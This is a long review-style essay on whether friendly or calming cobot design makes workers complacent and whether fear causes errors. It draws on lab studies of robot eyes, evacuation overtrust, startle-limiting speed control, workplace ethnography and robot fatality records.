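A robot's eyes can also show people what it is about to do. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025), in *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, had a Sawyer robot reach towards one of six coloured squares while 42 people tried to predict which one. The faster they answered, the more time they had for a memory task. A third of them saw eyes on the robot's screen that looked at the right square, a third saw arrows that pointed to it, and the rest saw neither. In two trials midway through the session, the eyes or arrows indicated the wrong square.

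Only 9 of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed these mismatches. But 20 of the 28 said they had never used the signals to predict the target or had done so only sometimes, so the result doesn't prove that a robot with eyes makes people complacent. The researchers had not told them what the signals meant, and some found it hard to tell whether the robot was indicating a near square or a far one. People mostly watched the arm itself, looking at it about 25 times in every six trials, compared with about 9 times for the screen.

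The people who missed the mismatches may therefore have been paying attention to a better source of information. Trust fell after the first block of trials, which had no errors, and rose after the block that did. Growing familiarity with the robot's movements may have affected trust more than the errors, which most people never noticed.

People who saw the eyes still looked at the target earlier than people who saw no signal, and the arrows had no comparable effect. But the eyes did not clearly improve people's predictions. By the last block, people took an average of 3.9 seconds with the eyes and 4.2 seconds without a signal, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

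In the follow-up, *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (2026), Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch made the signals easier to use. They explained what the eyes and arrows meant, exaggerated the difference between near and far squares, and let people watch a demonstration first. The signals also stayed fixed on the target from one second before the arm moved until the end of the reach. The researchers ran the study twice, with 42 people each time.

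This time the eyes helped people look at the target sooner and predict it faster. When the eyes or arrows were wrong, people looked at the true target later and responded more slowly. Performance largely recovered after more trials without errors. In most cases trust also grew while the signals were correct, fell after the errors and then returned.

The two projects suggest that the benefit and the danger both come from using the signal. Someone who relies on the robot's eyes does better when they are right and worse when they are wrong, while someone who ignores them gains little but is hard to mislead. The signals in the second project were correct in 36 of 38 trials, close to the circuit-board robot's success rate, and this was evidently enough for people to depend on them.

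Robot eyes that look towards the blade's next position could make the worker at the bench safer, but a faster average reaction time would not prove that they do. Any injuries would be most likely in the rare movements when the eyes look one way and the blade goes the other. An engineer would need to know how often that happens and how much later the worker pulls her hand away when it does. She may also recover less easily from an error than people did in the laboratory, where they lost a few seconds in a memory game.

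### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known example of people relying on an unreliable robot comes from a mock fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, which it did badly for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When people opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed its directions, although they could have left through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

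*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Georgia Tech's account of the research, reports 42 volunteers in total, most of them college students. The extra participants took part in smaller exploratory tests. Several people followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it had broken down. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions to a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

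Only 13 of the 26 people who followed the robot had seen it guide badly, so the result is less decisive than it sounds. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about 5 per cent of the time. Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, that the researchers had expected some people to trust the robot, but not everyone. The paper calls its evidence of overtrust preliminary.

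Participants may also have followed the robot for reasons other than blind faith in machines. The researchers think the robot may have become an authority figure to people who were short of time. It was brightly lit and had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, so it may have given the clearest directions in a smoky hallway. Participants may also have guessed that a university would not put them in a burning building. Comparing the robot with a lit arrow or a human guide would help show how much of the effect depended on the robot.

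The robot looked the same to everyone, so the experiment provides little evidence about friendliness. It does suggest that a feeling of danger won't necessarily make people examine a robot's advice more closely, because people followed the robot despite smoke and an alarm meant to create urgency. But the danger came from the fire, and the robot offered a way out of it, so the result may not apply to a worker who fears a robot arm itself.

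Simulated evacuations by some of the same researchers gave almost the opposite result. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, people steered through a virtual office on their own computers and had 30 seconds to escape. In the emergency, 71 per cent of those whose robot had first led them straight to a meeting room followed the robot, compared with 24 per cent of those whose robot had taken a detour through another room. In earlier simulations, with more than 1,000 participants in all, one mistake also put most people off following the robot.

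It isn't clear which result better predicts behaviour in a real fire. The simulation had many more participants and a proper comparison between good and bad guidance, but people sat safely at home with a marked exit in view. The mock fire was more realistic. People may judge a robot's record calmly when they are safe, but forget it when there is smoke in the corridor. They may also find it harder to walk away from a physical robot than from one on a screen.

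In the simulation, some of the robots that had taken a detour displayed a message when the emergency began. People were about as willing to follow a robot that apologized for the earlier delay, or promised to be a better guide "this time", as one that had guided them well. The message "This exit is closer" had a similar effect, though the robot's exit was about as far away as the marked one, and people did not try to check the claim. A promise or apology immediately after the detour had no clear effect.

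These messages did not make the robot a better guide, so they resemble a reassurance-only change, though they affected trust rather than fear. They are better evidence for the critics than the studies of robot faces, because they changed what people did as well as how they felt. But the researchers left out the 29 per cent of people who could not identify the robot's message afterwards. In practice many people would miss or forget such a message, so its overall effect would probably be weaker.

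### When people heed a polite robot

A pleasant robot could also make people more careful, if they are more willing to listen to its warnings. In *How a Robot's Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian tested this with 30 people who were solving Sudoku puzzles in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for experiments. A mobile robot interrupted them four times, to report once that the oven was on, twice that power plugs were on, and once that another robot was overheating. People could choose whether to act on each warning.

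The robot behaved politely toward half the participants. It said "Excuse me?", approached from the front and kept a suitable distance as it passed. With the others, it said "Hey!", came up from behind and passed too close. It worded its warnings the same way for both groups.

People tended to act on the polite robot's warnings more often than the rude robot's, especially the second time it mentioned the power plugs. People with the rude robot sometimes got up to look and then decided to do nothing. They also rated their robot as more discomforting (2.29 compared with 1.80). None of these differences was statistically significant, and the researchers presented the study as preliminary.

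The people who felt more at ease took more precautions, which is the opposite of what critics would expect, although the result was only a trend. Warnings can still fail if they irritate people. Holthaus and colleagues cite drivers who switched off a speed-warning system because it annoyed them, even though they agreed that it improved safety. Users might likewise disable the alarm on a cobot that alarms them every time it moves.

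But heeding a robot is only as safe as its advice. Holthaus and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the polite robot and wanted to interact with it, or may have trusted its judgment of danger more than their own. Its warnings were useful in this house, but if it had failed to notice the oven, people who relied on it might have assumed everything was fine, just as people in the circuit-board experiment tended to overlook defects that had no red mark.

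### Would fear keep people checking?

Reliability is the best-supported cause of reduced checking. People check ordinary automation less when it is reliable, and apparently do the same with another person's work, so the effect doesn't require a friendly face or a feeling of comfort. The effect of a robot's looks depends on what information they give people. Decorative eyes may distract people, while informative eyes guide their attention, for better or worse. A robot can also regain trust with a well-timed promise, even if it has done nothing to earn that trust.

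The role of fear is still largely a guess, because none of these experiments varied how frightening a robot was and then counted the failures people missed. The gap extends beyond these experiments. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hopko, Wang and Mehta, 2022) reviewed 61 papers on people who share a workspace with robots. Twenty measured trust and 15 measured anxiety, but few examined how people's states of mind affected the work.

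The review makes it plausible that comfort leads to complacency by increasing trust. People who feel safer with a cobot tend to trust it more, as in the quiz-game experiment, and people who trust it more tend to supervise it less. But these associations come from different studies, and people who trust a robot may supervise it less because it has proved reliable. If so, making it uglier would do little to make them watch it more closely.

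To keep people careful, fear would also have to last after they get used to the robot. A worker may be most afraid in her first week, when she would be checking carefully anyway, and least afraid a year later, even if that is when a safety guard fails.

A test of a friendly face beside a dummy blade should therefore include a long run of faultless cycles and a second job that competes for people's attention. Without the second job, the work of Parasuraman and colleagues suggests that everyone might stay alert, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the face was harmless. For the second job, they could pay people for each tray of scraps they clear. After the arm had worked perfectly for several hundred cycles, they could leave the guard open. If people beside the friendly arm missed the open guard more often than people beside a plain arm with the same record, the face would have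 made them more complacent. If both groups missed it equally often, employers would have more reason to worry about the arm's good record than about its friendly face.

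## Can fear itself cause errors and accidents?

Fear could keep a worker watching a robot arm and still leave her worse off if it also makes her flinch into a blade or lose track of her own work. People who favor less frightening robots argue that fear can cause both problems. A flinch lasts a fraction of a second, but it can injure someone even when the robot itself would never have hurt her. Anxiety can last a whole shift, and its most likely result is mistakes.

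### How a safe robot can cause an injury

Suppose a robot arm holds parts while a worker trims them with a knife. The arm is slow, padded and too weak to injure anyone. It swings round while she is looking down and, startled, she jerks her knife hand. If her hand moves at 2 m/s for a fifth of a second, it travels 40 cm, far enough to drive the knife into her other hand. The robot arm never touches her, and it would pass a test of its speed and force.

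Engineers can guard against such jerks by planning for the furthest and fastest movement a person could make. But as Kirschner and colleagues point out in *Expectable Motion Unit*, this can require keeping people and robots far apart even where a jerk is unlikely. They instead tried to make jerks rarer by keeping the robot arm's movements within what people expect.

In one experiment, 29 people sat in front of a tablet, within reach of a Panda robot arm, and took a quiz on handling the robot safely. Each question took several seconds of concentrated reading and then a tap on the answer, which was meant to occupy people much as assembly work would. They knew the arm would move. It traced squares some way off, then moved straight towards them and stopped between 0 and 25 cm from the tablet's edge. It approached at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 m/s in another.

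Two coders watched videos of the participants for signs of startle, such as a twitch, a freeze or a rapid blink, and of surprise, such as raised eyebrows. The arm's first approach clearly produced the most reactions. The researchers concluded that people had not expected it at all, and excluded it when calculating how often people reacted at each speed and distance. Their model therefore describes people who already know that the arm may come towards them, and probably underestimates how often a visitor would react.

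In the fast trials, the arm reached its highest speeds on the closest approaches because it had further to travel, so a reaction might have been due to the speed, the closeness or both.

### The lowest of three speeds

Kirschner and colleagues turned the results into a rule for the arm's controller. Whenever a person is within about 30 cm, the arm moves at

*v* = min(task speed, injury-safe speed, expected speed).

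The task speed is whatever the job calls for. The injury-safe speed comes from collision data, and depends on how heavy the arm is in its current pose, what shape would strike the person and which part of the body is at risk. The expected speed depends on how close the person is. The researchers set it with a straight line meant to keep reactions to 15 per cent of approaches. The speeds in their test fit the formula

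expected speed = 0.03 + 1.5*d*,

with *d* in metres and the speed in metres per second. At 20 cm this gives 0.33 m/s. If the task calls for 1 m/s and a collision would be harmless at up to 0.5 m/s, the arm moves at 0.33 m/s. If a heavier tool lowers the injury-safe speed to 0.2 m/s, the arm moves at 0.2 m/s, and the worker's expectations make no difference.

Eleven new people then took the quiz with the rule switched on.

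| Distance from the tablet's edge | Arm's speed | Reactions seen by the first coder | Reactions seen by the second coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 0.405 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 20 cm | 0.33 m/s | 5% | 0% |
| 15 cm | 0.255 m/s | 0% | 5% |
| 10 cm | 0.18 m/s | 13% | 13% |
| 5 cm | 0.105 m/s | 19% | 14% |
| 0 cm | 0.03 m/s | 25% | 50% |

The researchers count this as a success at five of the six distances, although the first coder's figure at 5 cm is over the limit. The closest approach clearly failed. People reacted more often than at any other distance, even though the arm was moving at only 3 cm a second, about 4 cm from their fingertips. Slowing it further would hardly have helped, so at that range people may have been reacting to the arm's closeness rather than its speed.

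The good results at greater distances are also uncertain. A single reaction accounted for a difference of five percentage points between the coders, which implies only about 20 approaches at each distance. One reaction in 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 25 per cent. The coders also agreed less than in the first experiment, possibly because the reactions were weaker and harder to spot. The second experiment had no group that met the arm without the rule, so the only comparison is with the earlier participants, who were about six years older on average. Both experiments used the same model of arm, and one of the researchers, Sami Haddadin, declared that he held shares in its manufacturer.

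A bigger problem for estimating injury risk is that the coders counted an approach as causing an involuntary motion even if the person only blinked or raised an eyebrow, which wouldn't push a knife into someone's hand. The share of approaches that caused a dangerous jerk was probably much lower than the percentages in the table. To estimate it, researchers would have to track how far and in which direction people's hands moved.

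Hamad and colleagues, who include Kirschner and Haddadin, report that a later version of the controller plans the arm's path as well as its speed, so that it reaches its target as quickly as the limits allow. They also describe another study, in which people's age, gender, profession and anxiety about technology had no significant effect on how often they reacted, but people quickly got used to the arm's movements. Habituation was also the only significant influence in a study with mostly young participants. The researchers still call for a larger study in both factories and homes, with people of more varied ages and experience.

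### Surprise and fear can pull in opposite directions

A person can be surprised without being afraid, because surprise comes from a broken expectation. A worker who has relaxed beside the same robot arm for months may be more surprised when it swings the wrong way than a newcomer who has no idea what it will do. A design that calms workers by leading them to expect nothing unusual could therefore make them more likely to be startled.

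In laboratory experiments, people waiting for an electric shock blink harder at a sudden noise than people who feel safe. Kirschner and colleagues cite a 2015 review of this effect in aviation as a reason to think that fear worsens involuntary movements near robots. If they are right, a frightened worker will tend to jerk harder than a calm one when the same robot movement surprises both.

A friendly face could therefore make the worker less likely to jerk when the arm surprises her, but also cause it to surprise her more often. Suppose the arm surprises her 100 times a year while she is wary of it, and she jerks 30 per cent of the time. The face calms her, so she jerks only 20 per cent of the time, but she also watches the arm less, so it surprises her 200 times. Her jerks rise from 30 a year to 40. If it had surprised her only 120 times, they would have fallen to 24. With these figures,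 the face reduces her jerks only if surprises increase by less than half. No experiment has measured either effect for a robot's face.

A warning lamp avoids this trade-off if she notices it, because it leads to fewer surprises whether or not she is afraid. An arm that always follows the same path should help in the same way.

The tablet experiment can't separate the effects of surprise and fear. People were least prepared at the first approach, but they may also have been most nervous then, and both surprise and nervousness would have faded during the session. In the later study, anxiety about technology had no significant effect, which gives some reason to think that expectation matters more than fear. However, a person can be anxious about technology in general and still feel calm beside a particular robot arm.

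### The Yerkes–Dodson curve

Writers on stress often use the Yerkes–Dodson law to explain how anxiety affects work. They usually draw it as an upside-down U, in which people perform badly when drowsy, best when moderately aroused, and badly again when very tense. Critics of less frightening robots can use the curve to argue that a relaxed worker is not alert enough, while defenders can use it to argue that a frightened worker is too tense and needs calming.

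In 1908, Yerkes and Dodson trained mice to tell a lighter box from a darker one by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. The mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but milder shocks worked better when the difference was hard to see. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* quotes Harlow, who found that intense pain could help monkeys learn a simple avoidance response but kept them from solving any problem of moderate complexity. It also describes how the psychologist Donald Hebb simplified Yerkes and Dodson's finding into a single curve that left out the difficulty of the task. According to *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models*, Hebb's version has been the widely accepted one for the last 50 years.

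If the original pattern holds for people at work, fear might make a worker do worse at fiddly assembly work without slowing her down when she needs to pull her hand away. But not all human results fit this pattern. *The Influence of Cortisol, Flow, and Anxiety on Performance in E-Sports* cites an experiment by Arent and Landers in which even a simple reaction-time task produced the upside-down U.

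The curve is also hard to disprove. In *A decrease in physiological arousal accompanied by stable behavioral performance*, people's arousal fell during a session but their recall did not change. The researchers suggested that everyone had stayed within the best part of the curve. They could also have explained better recall by saying that people started out too tense, or worse recall by saying that people became too relaxed.

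*A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* reports broad agreement that moderate arousal is best, although the exact shape of the curve relating arousal to performance is still disputed. An engineer can't use this curve to decide whether a particular worker needs calming, because it doesn't show where the peak lies for the worker's task or which side of it the worker is on. *How light reshapes the mind* makes the related criticism that the curve describes a pattern without explaining which part of a decision arousal affects.

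### What anxiety does to attention

Attentional control theory, which Michael Eysenck and colleagues proposed in 2007, offers a mechanism by which fear could cause errors. People direct some of their attention deliberately towards their task, while sudden or threatening things capture the rest. According to the theory, anxiety shifts the balance towards threats, making it harder to ignore them and to switch between tasks. Anxious people can often make up for this by trying harder, so their results may look normal. They are more likely to make mistakes when a task leaves them no effort to spare.

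If the robot arm carries the blade, fear draws the attention of the worker at the bench to the thing most likely to injure her, which is the vigilance that critics want to keep. If she is holding the knife herself, the same fear draws her attention away from it. Fear could also distract her from a hot surface beside her or a colleague pushing a trolley behind her. Fear of a robot is therefore most useful where the robot is the main hazard, and it could easily be harmful where the robot poses little danger but other things in the workplace do.

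The theory also suggests that fear might reverse the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found in busy people. A frightened person might keep checking the robot arm and neglect her other work, letting scraps pile up or putting parts in the wrong way round. Whether that makes her safer depends on whether the arm or the other work can hurt her. This is only a prediction, because most tests of the theory have compared more and less anxious people on laboratory tasks, with no machine nearby to fear.

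### What stress does to work beside a robot

Studies of people working beside robots measure stress more often than mistakes. In *Assessment of Mental Stress on Human Operators Induced by the Assembly Support*, Kato and Arai (2009) found that bodily signs of stress increased when an industrial arm approached faster or came closer, and Arai and colleagues later advised keeping such arms two metres away. These signs also increased when the researchers added a spoken guide and a light pointer to written instructions, although both were meant to help. Signals added to reassure people can evidently also burden them.

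Renz, Dargahi Nobari and colleagues (2024), in *Does it Feel Safer?*, had 20 young men assemble wooden toys near a robot arm. In one condition the arm worked at a separate table, and in the others it brought them parts. The men reported a workload 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations higher when they shared a workspace with the arm. Whether it put the parts on the table or in their hands made little difference. The researchers counted each man's result from the separate table three times in the main analysis, which makes the increase in workload look more certain than it is.

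They also compared three controllers for the arm. The default stopped the arm only when it hit something. The second steered it around the person's current position, and the third also avoided where it predicted the person would be 0.4 seconds later. The second lowered reported workload significantly compared with the default, but the third did not, even though it had done better on objective measures in earlier work. Renz and colleagues think people couldn't make sense of an arm swerving to avoid a position they had not yet taken. If so, a controller can make collisions less likely while making the arm's movements more surprising.

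A robot that people find easier to be near can also help them work faster. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared a robot that planned its path around the person with one that always took the shortest path. With the first robot, people finished the task 5.57 per cent faster, waited 2.96 per cent less, and felt safer and more comfortable. The robot also waited 17.3 per cent less.

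People felt safer with the robot that planned around them, and their average distance from it was 15.1 per cent greater. This may not be evidence against the critics, because the robot was steering away from people and may have produced the extra distance by itself. Person and robot also moved at the same time 19.9 per cent more, which gave them more chances to collide. The greater distance may have outweighed this, but the published results don't include a collision rate.

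Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, also found that teamwork was smoother when the robot's movements made its goal obvious than when they merely matched what people expected. Movements planned only to get the job done could harm coordination and make the task less efficient. People may have worked better because they knew where the robot's arm was going, whether or not they were less afraid of it.

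### Mistakes beside a faster arm

The clearest evidence on people's own mistakes comes from Pereira, Arruda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Physical Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration*. They asked 25 people to check the expiry dates on food cans and set the cans out in order for a Sawyer robot to collect, and analysed the results from 21 of them. The robot moved at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 m/s, and people put the cans either an elbow's reach or a full arm's length away.

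People made more mistakes as the robot's speed increased from 0.3 to 0.9 m/s, and their results varied most from person to person at the top speed. Reported workload, which included a rating of stress, was higher at 0.9 m/s than at either of the two slower speeds. Distance alone had no significant effect on workload, but workload was highest when the robot was both fast and close. This fits the finding by Hostettler and colleagues that workload fell with a robot that slowed down near people.

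The statistical test treated repeated results from the same people as if they came from different people, so its *p*-value is only a rough guide. The cause of the mistakes is even less certain. A fast robot may frighten people, but it also collects each can sooner and gives them less time to read the next date, so even someone who felt no fear could make more mistakes. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the arm move quickly and then wait, so that people had as much time per can as they did with the slow arm. If mistakes still increased, fear or distraction would be a more likely cause than hurry.

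Workers may also want a fast robot despite the strain. In *Relationship between acceptance of collaborative robots and stress* (2024), 25 people assembled parts with YuMi, a small cobot that ran at two speeds. At the higher speed, they thought they could work faster and be more productive, but they also reported a higher workload.

### When the robot makes the mistake

A larger study, *Analysing Stress and Perceived Safety in Human-Cobot Collaboration* (Biton, Cohen and Shoval, 2026), tested how people respond when the robot goes wrong. Eighty engineering students each did two tasks with a cobot. In one, the student and the robot took turns adding blocks to a tower, and the robot waited until the student's hand had left the shared space. In the other, they moved a ball along a path by pulling on strings, each controlling one direction.

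The researchers varied how closely people had to coordinate with the robot (the "task proximity" in the title), not how far away they stood. They also varied whether people received spoken guidance, guidance on a screen, both or neither. In the ball task, they sometimes projected instructions and the robot's intentions onto the workspace.

People built the tower fastest without extra guidance, presumably because taking turns was already simple. They moved the ball fastest with the projection, which they also rated best for comfort and trust. In the ball task, richer guidance helped most after the robot had made a wrong movement.

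The researchers introduced three kinds of fault: the robot stopped and went into a fault state, gave late or contradictory information, or made a safe but unexpected movement, such as pulling the ball the wrong way. The unexpected movements reduced perceived safety most and caused the largest rise in a stress index based on variations in heart rate. Stopping mainly made people think the robot was less reliable, but their bodily reactions lasted beyond the fault.

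These results suggest that a movement can alarm people because it is unexpected, even when it can't hurt them, but they don't show that alarmed people then made mistakes. The researchers caused the robot's errors and measured the stress that followed, so the study provides evidence that errors cause stress, not the reverse. Biton and colleagues describe their results on robot errors as preliminary and report no averages or effect sizes to show how large the changes were.

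One result suggests that arousal is not always harmful. The projection increased activity in the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for fight or flight, but people worked faster and liked it. Biton and colleagues interpret the increased activity as engagement. A robot that slowed down whenever a worker's pulse rose might therefore interrupt her when she was working well.

Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues tested a robot of this kind with 48 people in *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* (2022). Slowing the robot according to people's heart rate reduced productivity without making them feel safer. When the robot did not use their heart rate, people felt safer if it followed a fixed path than if it kept replanning its route, although the fixed path may have reduced productivity. All four versions slowed or stopped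 for people who came close, so the fixed path probably reassured them because it was easier to predict.

### Injuries, or only lost time?

None of these experiments reported injuries or near misses. Most provide evidence about comfort, workload and speed of work. The startle experiments are the most relevant to physical safety, because a jerk can injure someone directly, but their counts included blinks as well as jerks. The mistakes with the food cans show that accuracy can suffer too. Misreading a date wouldn't injure the worker, but a similar lapse could if she had to lock a guard before reaching under it.

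It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from fear, because in almost every case the researchers changed how the arm moved, which simultaneously changed how much time people had, what they could predict and how they felt. Critics have the same problem when they argue that comfort makes people careless. The proposed test with a dummy blade, in which only the arm's face differs, would help evaluate both arguments if researchers also counted people's mistakes.

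Mistakes can waste a lot of time even if they never injure anyone. If fear makes the worker spoil one extra part in every hundred, she spoils two more in a shift of 200 parts. At 20 minutes of rework each, she loses 40 minutes a shift, or 10,000 minutes over 250 shifts. One injury in the earlier examples takes up as much working time, but it also brings pain and the risk of permanent damage. Her employer might reasonably pay to make the arm less frightening just to save that time, but shouldn't count on fewer injuries unless the new design also surprises her less often or leaves her more attention for the knife.

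## What happens in workplaces as people get used to robots?

Most experiments on comfort and carelessness end within a few hours, but a factory worker may spend years beside the same robot arm. She picks up habits from her colleagues, answers to a manager for her output, and learns which warnings she can ignore. Few researchers have watched this happen. One exception is *Filtering Touch* (Barker and Jewitt, 2021), a detailed ethnography of two British workplaces, including a glass factory where a cobot had taken over part of a hot and dangerous job.

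### A cobot in a glass factory

The factory's machines mould molten glass into bottles. Operators keep the moulds oiled by reaching in with a brush on a stick, a job they call swabbing. Smoke blows into their faces, and a stick that gets stuck can catch fire. The cobot swabs one side of the moulds and an operator swabs the other, sometimes at the same time, so the two share a workspace.

A field researcher spent a week at the factory, following the shifts and talking to operators, and a week at a waste-sorting centre. The factory did not let the researcher touch the machinery, so operators taught swabbing in a virtual-reality simulator. Barker and Jewitt also drew on eight recorded interviews of 30 to 90 minutes each.

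Operators said they had hesitated at first to move into the cobot's path, in case it hit them. One said he soon stopped thinking about dangerous contact. The operators also saw the cobot as different from the glass machines, which would keep closing on a hand left in a mould. They saw robots as "much more advanced and aware of you, less likely to hurt you".

Operators took longer to trust the quality of the cobot's work. If it swabs a mould badly and defective bottles turn up later on the line, the operator gets the blame. One line specialist changed his mind after his share of acceptable bottles rose from about 85 per cent to 90. He named the cobot Deborah and said he had come to "love" working with it.

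The difference may come from the feedback people get. Bad swabbing soon leads to rejected bottles, but a failed safety sensor goes unnoticed until somebody is in the way. Operators may therefore have kept checking the cobot's swabbing and stopped thinking about the sensor, even though its failure could injure them, much as busy people in the laboratory stopped watching reliable automation. But Barker and Jewitt did not measure how often anyone checked the swabbing or the sensor.

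### Why did the fear fade?

Friendly design is the least likely explanation. Barker and Jewitt mention no face or voice on the cobot, and they say people named it without crediting it with human qualities in any meaningful way. The line specialist grew fond of it after his production figures improved.

Repeated safe exposure is a better explanation, because fear also faded around the glass machines, which could crush a hand and which nobody had designed to seem friendly. Two operators recalled that the heat and the prospect of touching the machines were "daunting" at first. After years of working with them, one of the operators said, "I just look at it".

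But exposure may not fully explain why the fear faded. Workers apparently took years to lose their fear of the glass machines but lost their fear of the cobot quickly. The cobot may have seemed less threatening because they were already used to something worse, or they may have felt calmer because they believed it was aware of them. If the belief made the difference, critics of comfortable robots have a point, because a cobot's reputation could remove a fear that would otherwise have lasted much longer. The comparison is rough, since it rests on a few people's memories, with no dates.

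Barker and Jewitt do not say whether the cobot detects people at a distance or only on contact, so it is unclear whether the operators understood the safety system correctly. If it stopped only on contact, the operator was right that it was less likely to hurt him than the glass machines, but wrong to think it was aware of him before it touched him. The mistake would matter if the arm were holding a hot tool, which could burn him before the arm stopped.

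Colleagues can also teach people to override their fear. One operator said others mocked him as "fairy liquid hands", after a brand of washing-up liquid, because he couldn't hold hot tools for long. Trainers told newcomers to drop anything hot, but another operator said you wouldn't want to because you would "lose face". So employers may not be able to rely on fear to keep people safe when workers mock each other for showing it.

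The established operators' description of newcomers gives some support to those who defend making robots comfortable to work around. They said newcomers tended to drop tools, panic when something got stuck, and freeze or rush when short of time. They also said newcomers concentrated so hard on the task that they missed other signs that something was wrong. Newcomers were probably among the most frightened people on the floor, but by this account they were not the most watchful. However, inexperience could explain their mistakes just as well as fear, and experienced workers may exaggerate how badly beginners perform.

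Calm operators may even have been more attentive. One said the cobot left him more time to step back and see the bigger picture. The operator who no longer thought about contact may have become careless, or he may have kept clear of the arm out of habit, as an electrician isolates a circuit without feeling afraid. To find out, the researchers would have had to record where operators stood, where they looked and how often the cobot nearly hit them.

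The field researcher at the waste-sorting centre also grew used to the smell and feel of the rubbish, until a cold liquid seeped through a glove and made them recoil. When some syringes came down the line on the same shift, the researcher began to pick more cautiously, even though the syringes were unused and had no needles. This is one person's diary, and it doesn't say how long the extra caution lasted. But it suggests that people can quickly become careful again when something reminds them of a danger.

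### What do safety agencies say about complacency?

Warnings that people will become complacent around cobots are common, but there is little evidence behind them. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says that too much trust may lead to overreliance and reduced vigilance, and so cause more accidents. It also warns that too little trust, for example after false alarms, can make workers anxious and distracted. It gives no figures for either effect. ISCRR (2024), an Australian research institute, says that workers who trust a cobot too much "could become complacent", but it also gives no data. Both warnings about complacency are reasonable expert opinion and fit the laboratory research, but neither includes a documented case.

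EU-OSHA has indirect evidence from a survey, in which cobots were associated with more intense work, less autonomy and more working alone. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people became complacent when they had other work to do, so more intense work could make people check a cobot less. A person working alone also has nobody else to press the emergency stop. But the survey can't show that cobots caused these conditions, or that the conditions made anyone miss a failure.

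*Collaborative Robotics and Worker Safety* (2026), an ergonomics paper, attributes the dangers of a shared workspace to unexpected movements, poor coordination, and faults in programming or design. Its summary does not list complacency among the risks and gives no injury figures.

The most substantial of these sources is *Working safely with collaborative robots*, a report for the government of New South Wales. Amin, Cockburn and colleagues (2022) reviewed 114 of the most cited academic papers by hand, along with 24 other documents, and interviewed 15 people who made, sold, installed, studied or used cobots or were thinking of buying one. They found that users often assumed a cobot was inherently safe, or had "common sense" that would stop it from hurting anyone. One potential buyer, an executive in a major manufacturing industry, told them that "you don't have to worry about the risks with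 cobots".

The executive did not yet own a cobot, so neither habituation nor a soothing design at the bench can explain that remark. The belief probably came from the way companies sell these robots. This overtrust can cause harm long before an operator arrives. Suppliers told Amin and colleagues that they vouch only for the arm, its controller, the cable between them and the handheld control unit. The buyer may attach a gripper from a conventional industrial robot, or a blade. Users rarely tested a new task before running it in full.

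A few of the interviews describe particular incidents:

- One user fixed a drill to a cobot with plastic zip ties, and realised only later that he or she could not have switched it off immediately in an emergency.
- A cobot took an unexpected path and punched through a Perspex screen.
- A user forgot to turn a cobot off and then saw it drifting across the workspace.

These cases show that people make dangerous mistakes with cobots, but not how often. None clearly involves a worker who had grown comfortable beside an arm and stopped watching it. The drill case is closest to the critics' worry. The user may have taken less care because the robot seemed safe, but may also have wanted to save money. Tools made for cobots were expensive, so people often used unsuitable ones.

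The interviews also suggest that cobots do not always make people calm. Even experienced users were nervous when a cobot moved fast or carried a heavy load, and some worried about unexpected movements. Workers' fear of losing their jobs, which a gentler-feeling arm would not address, could also create a physical hazard. An installer described workers who deleted lines of a robot's program so that it would skip a check and crash into something.

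Amin and colleagues interviewed only one operator in advanced manufacturing, whom several other participants had recommended as a model case. Most participants viewed cobots favourably, and many were reluctant to describe incidents that might implicate their employers, so the researchers asked about colleagues and the wider industry instead. Pandemic restrictions also prevented the planned site visits. The report is therefore good evidence that some people in the industry hold mistaken beliefs about cobots, but it can't show how those beliefs change behaviour on a factory floor.

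### Whom do robots kill, and during which tasks?

Accident records cover far more workplaces than an ethnographer could visit. The fullest analysis of American deaths is *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years.

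Layne's count is lower than the 61 deaths that the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, where he works, had already counted over a shorter period, and he does not explain why. The census had no separate code for robots, and the two counts may have defined them differently. Layne thinks his search probably missed some deaths.

At least 24 of the 41 people died while somebody was maintaining the robot. The kind of maintenance is known in 17 of these cases, and 12 of those involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or finding a fault. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the person. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, says that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing, set-up or adjustment, when a worker may be temporarily within the robot's reach.

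Layne also describes several deaths that investigators examined in detail. In 1984 a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck them. Another worker was on top of a robot, looking for tools left after maintenance, when the moulding machine started its next cycle. A third worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them.

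The last two deaths fit the earlier point that a stopped machine gives people little reason to feel afraid. Clearing a jam may even allow the robot to move again, so fear protects workers much less reliably than cutting the power does.

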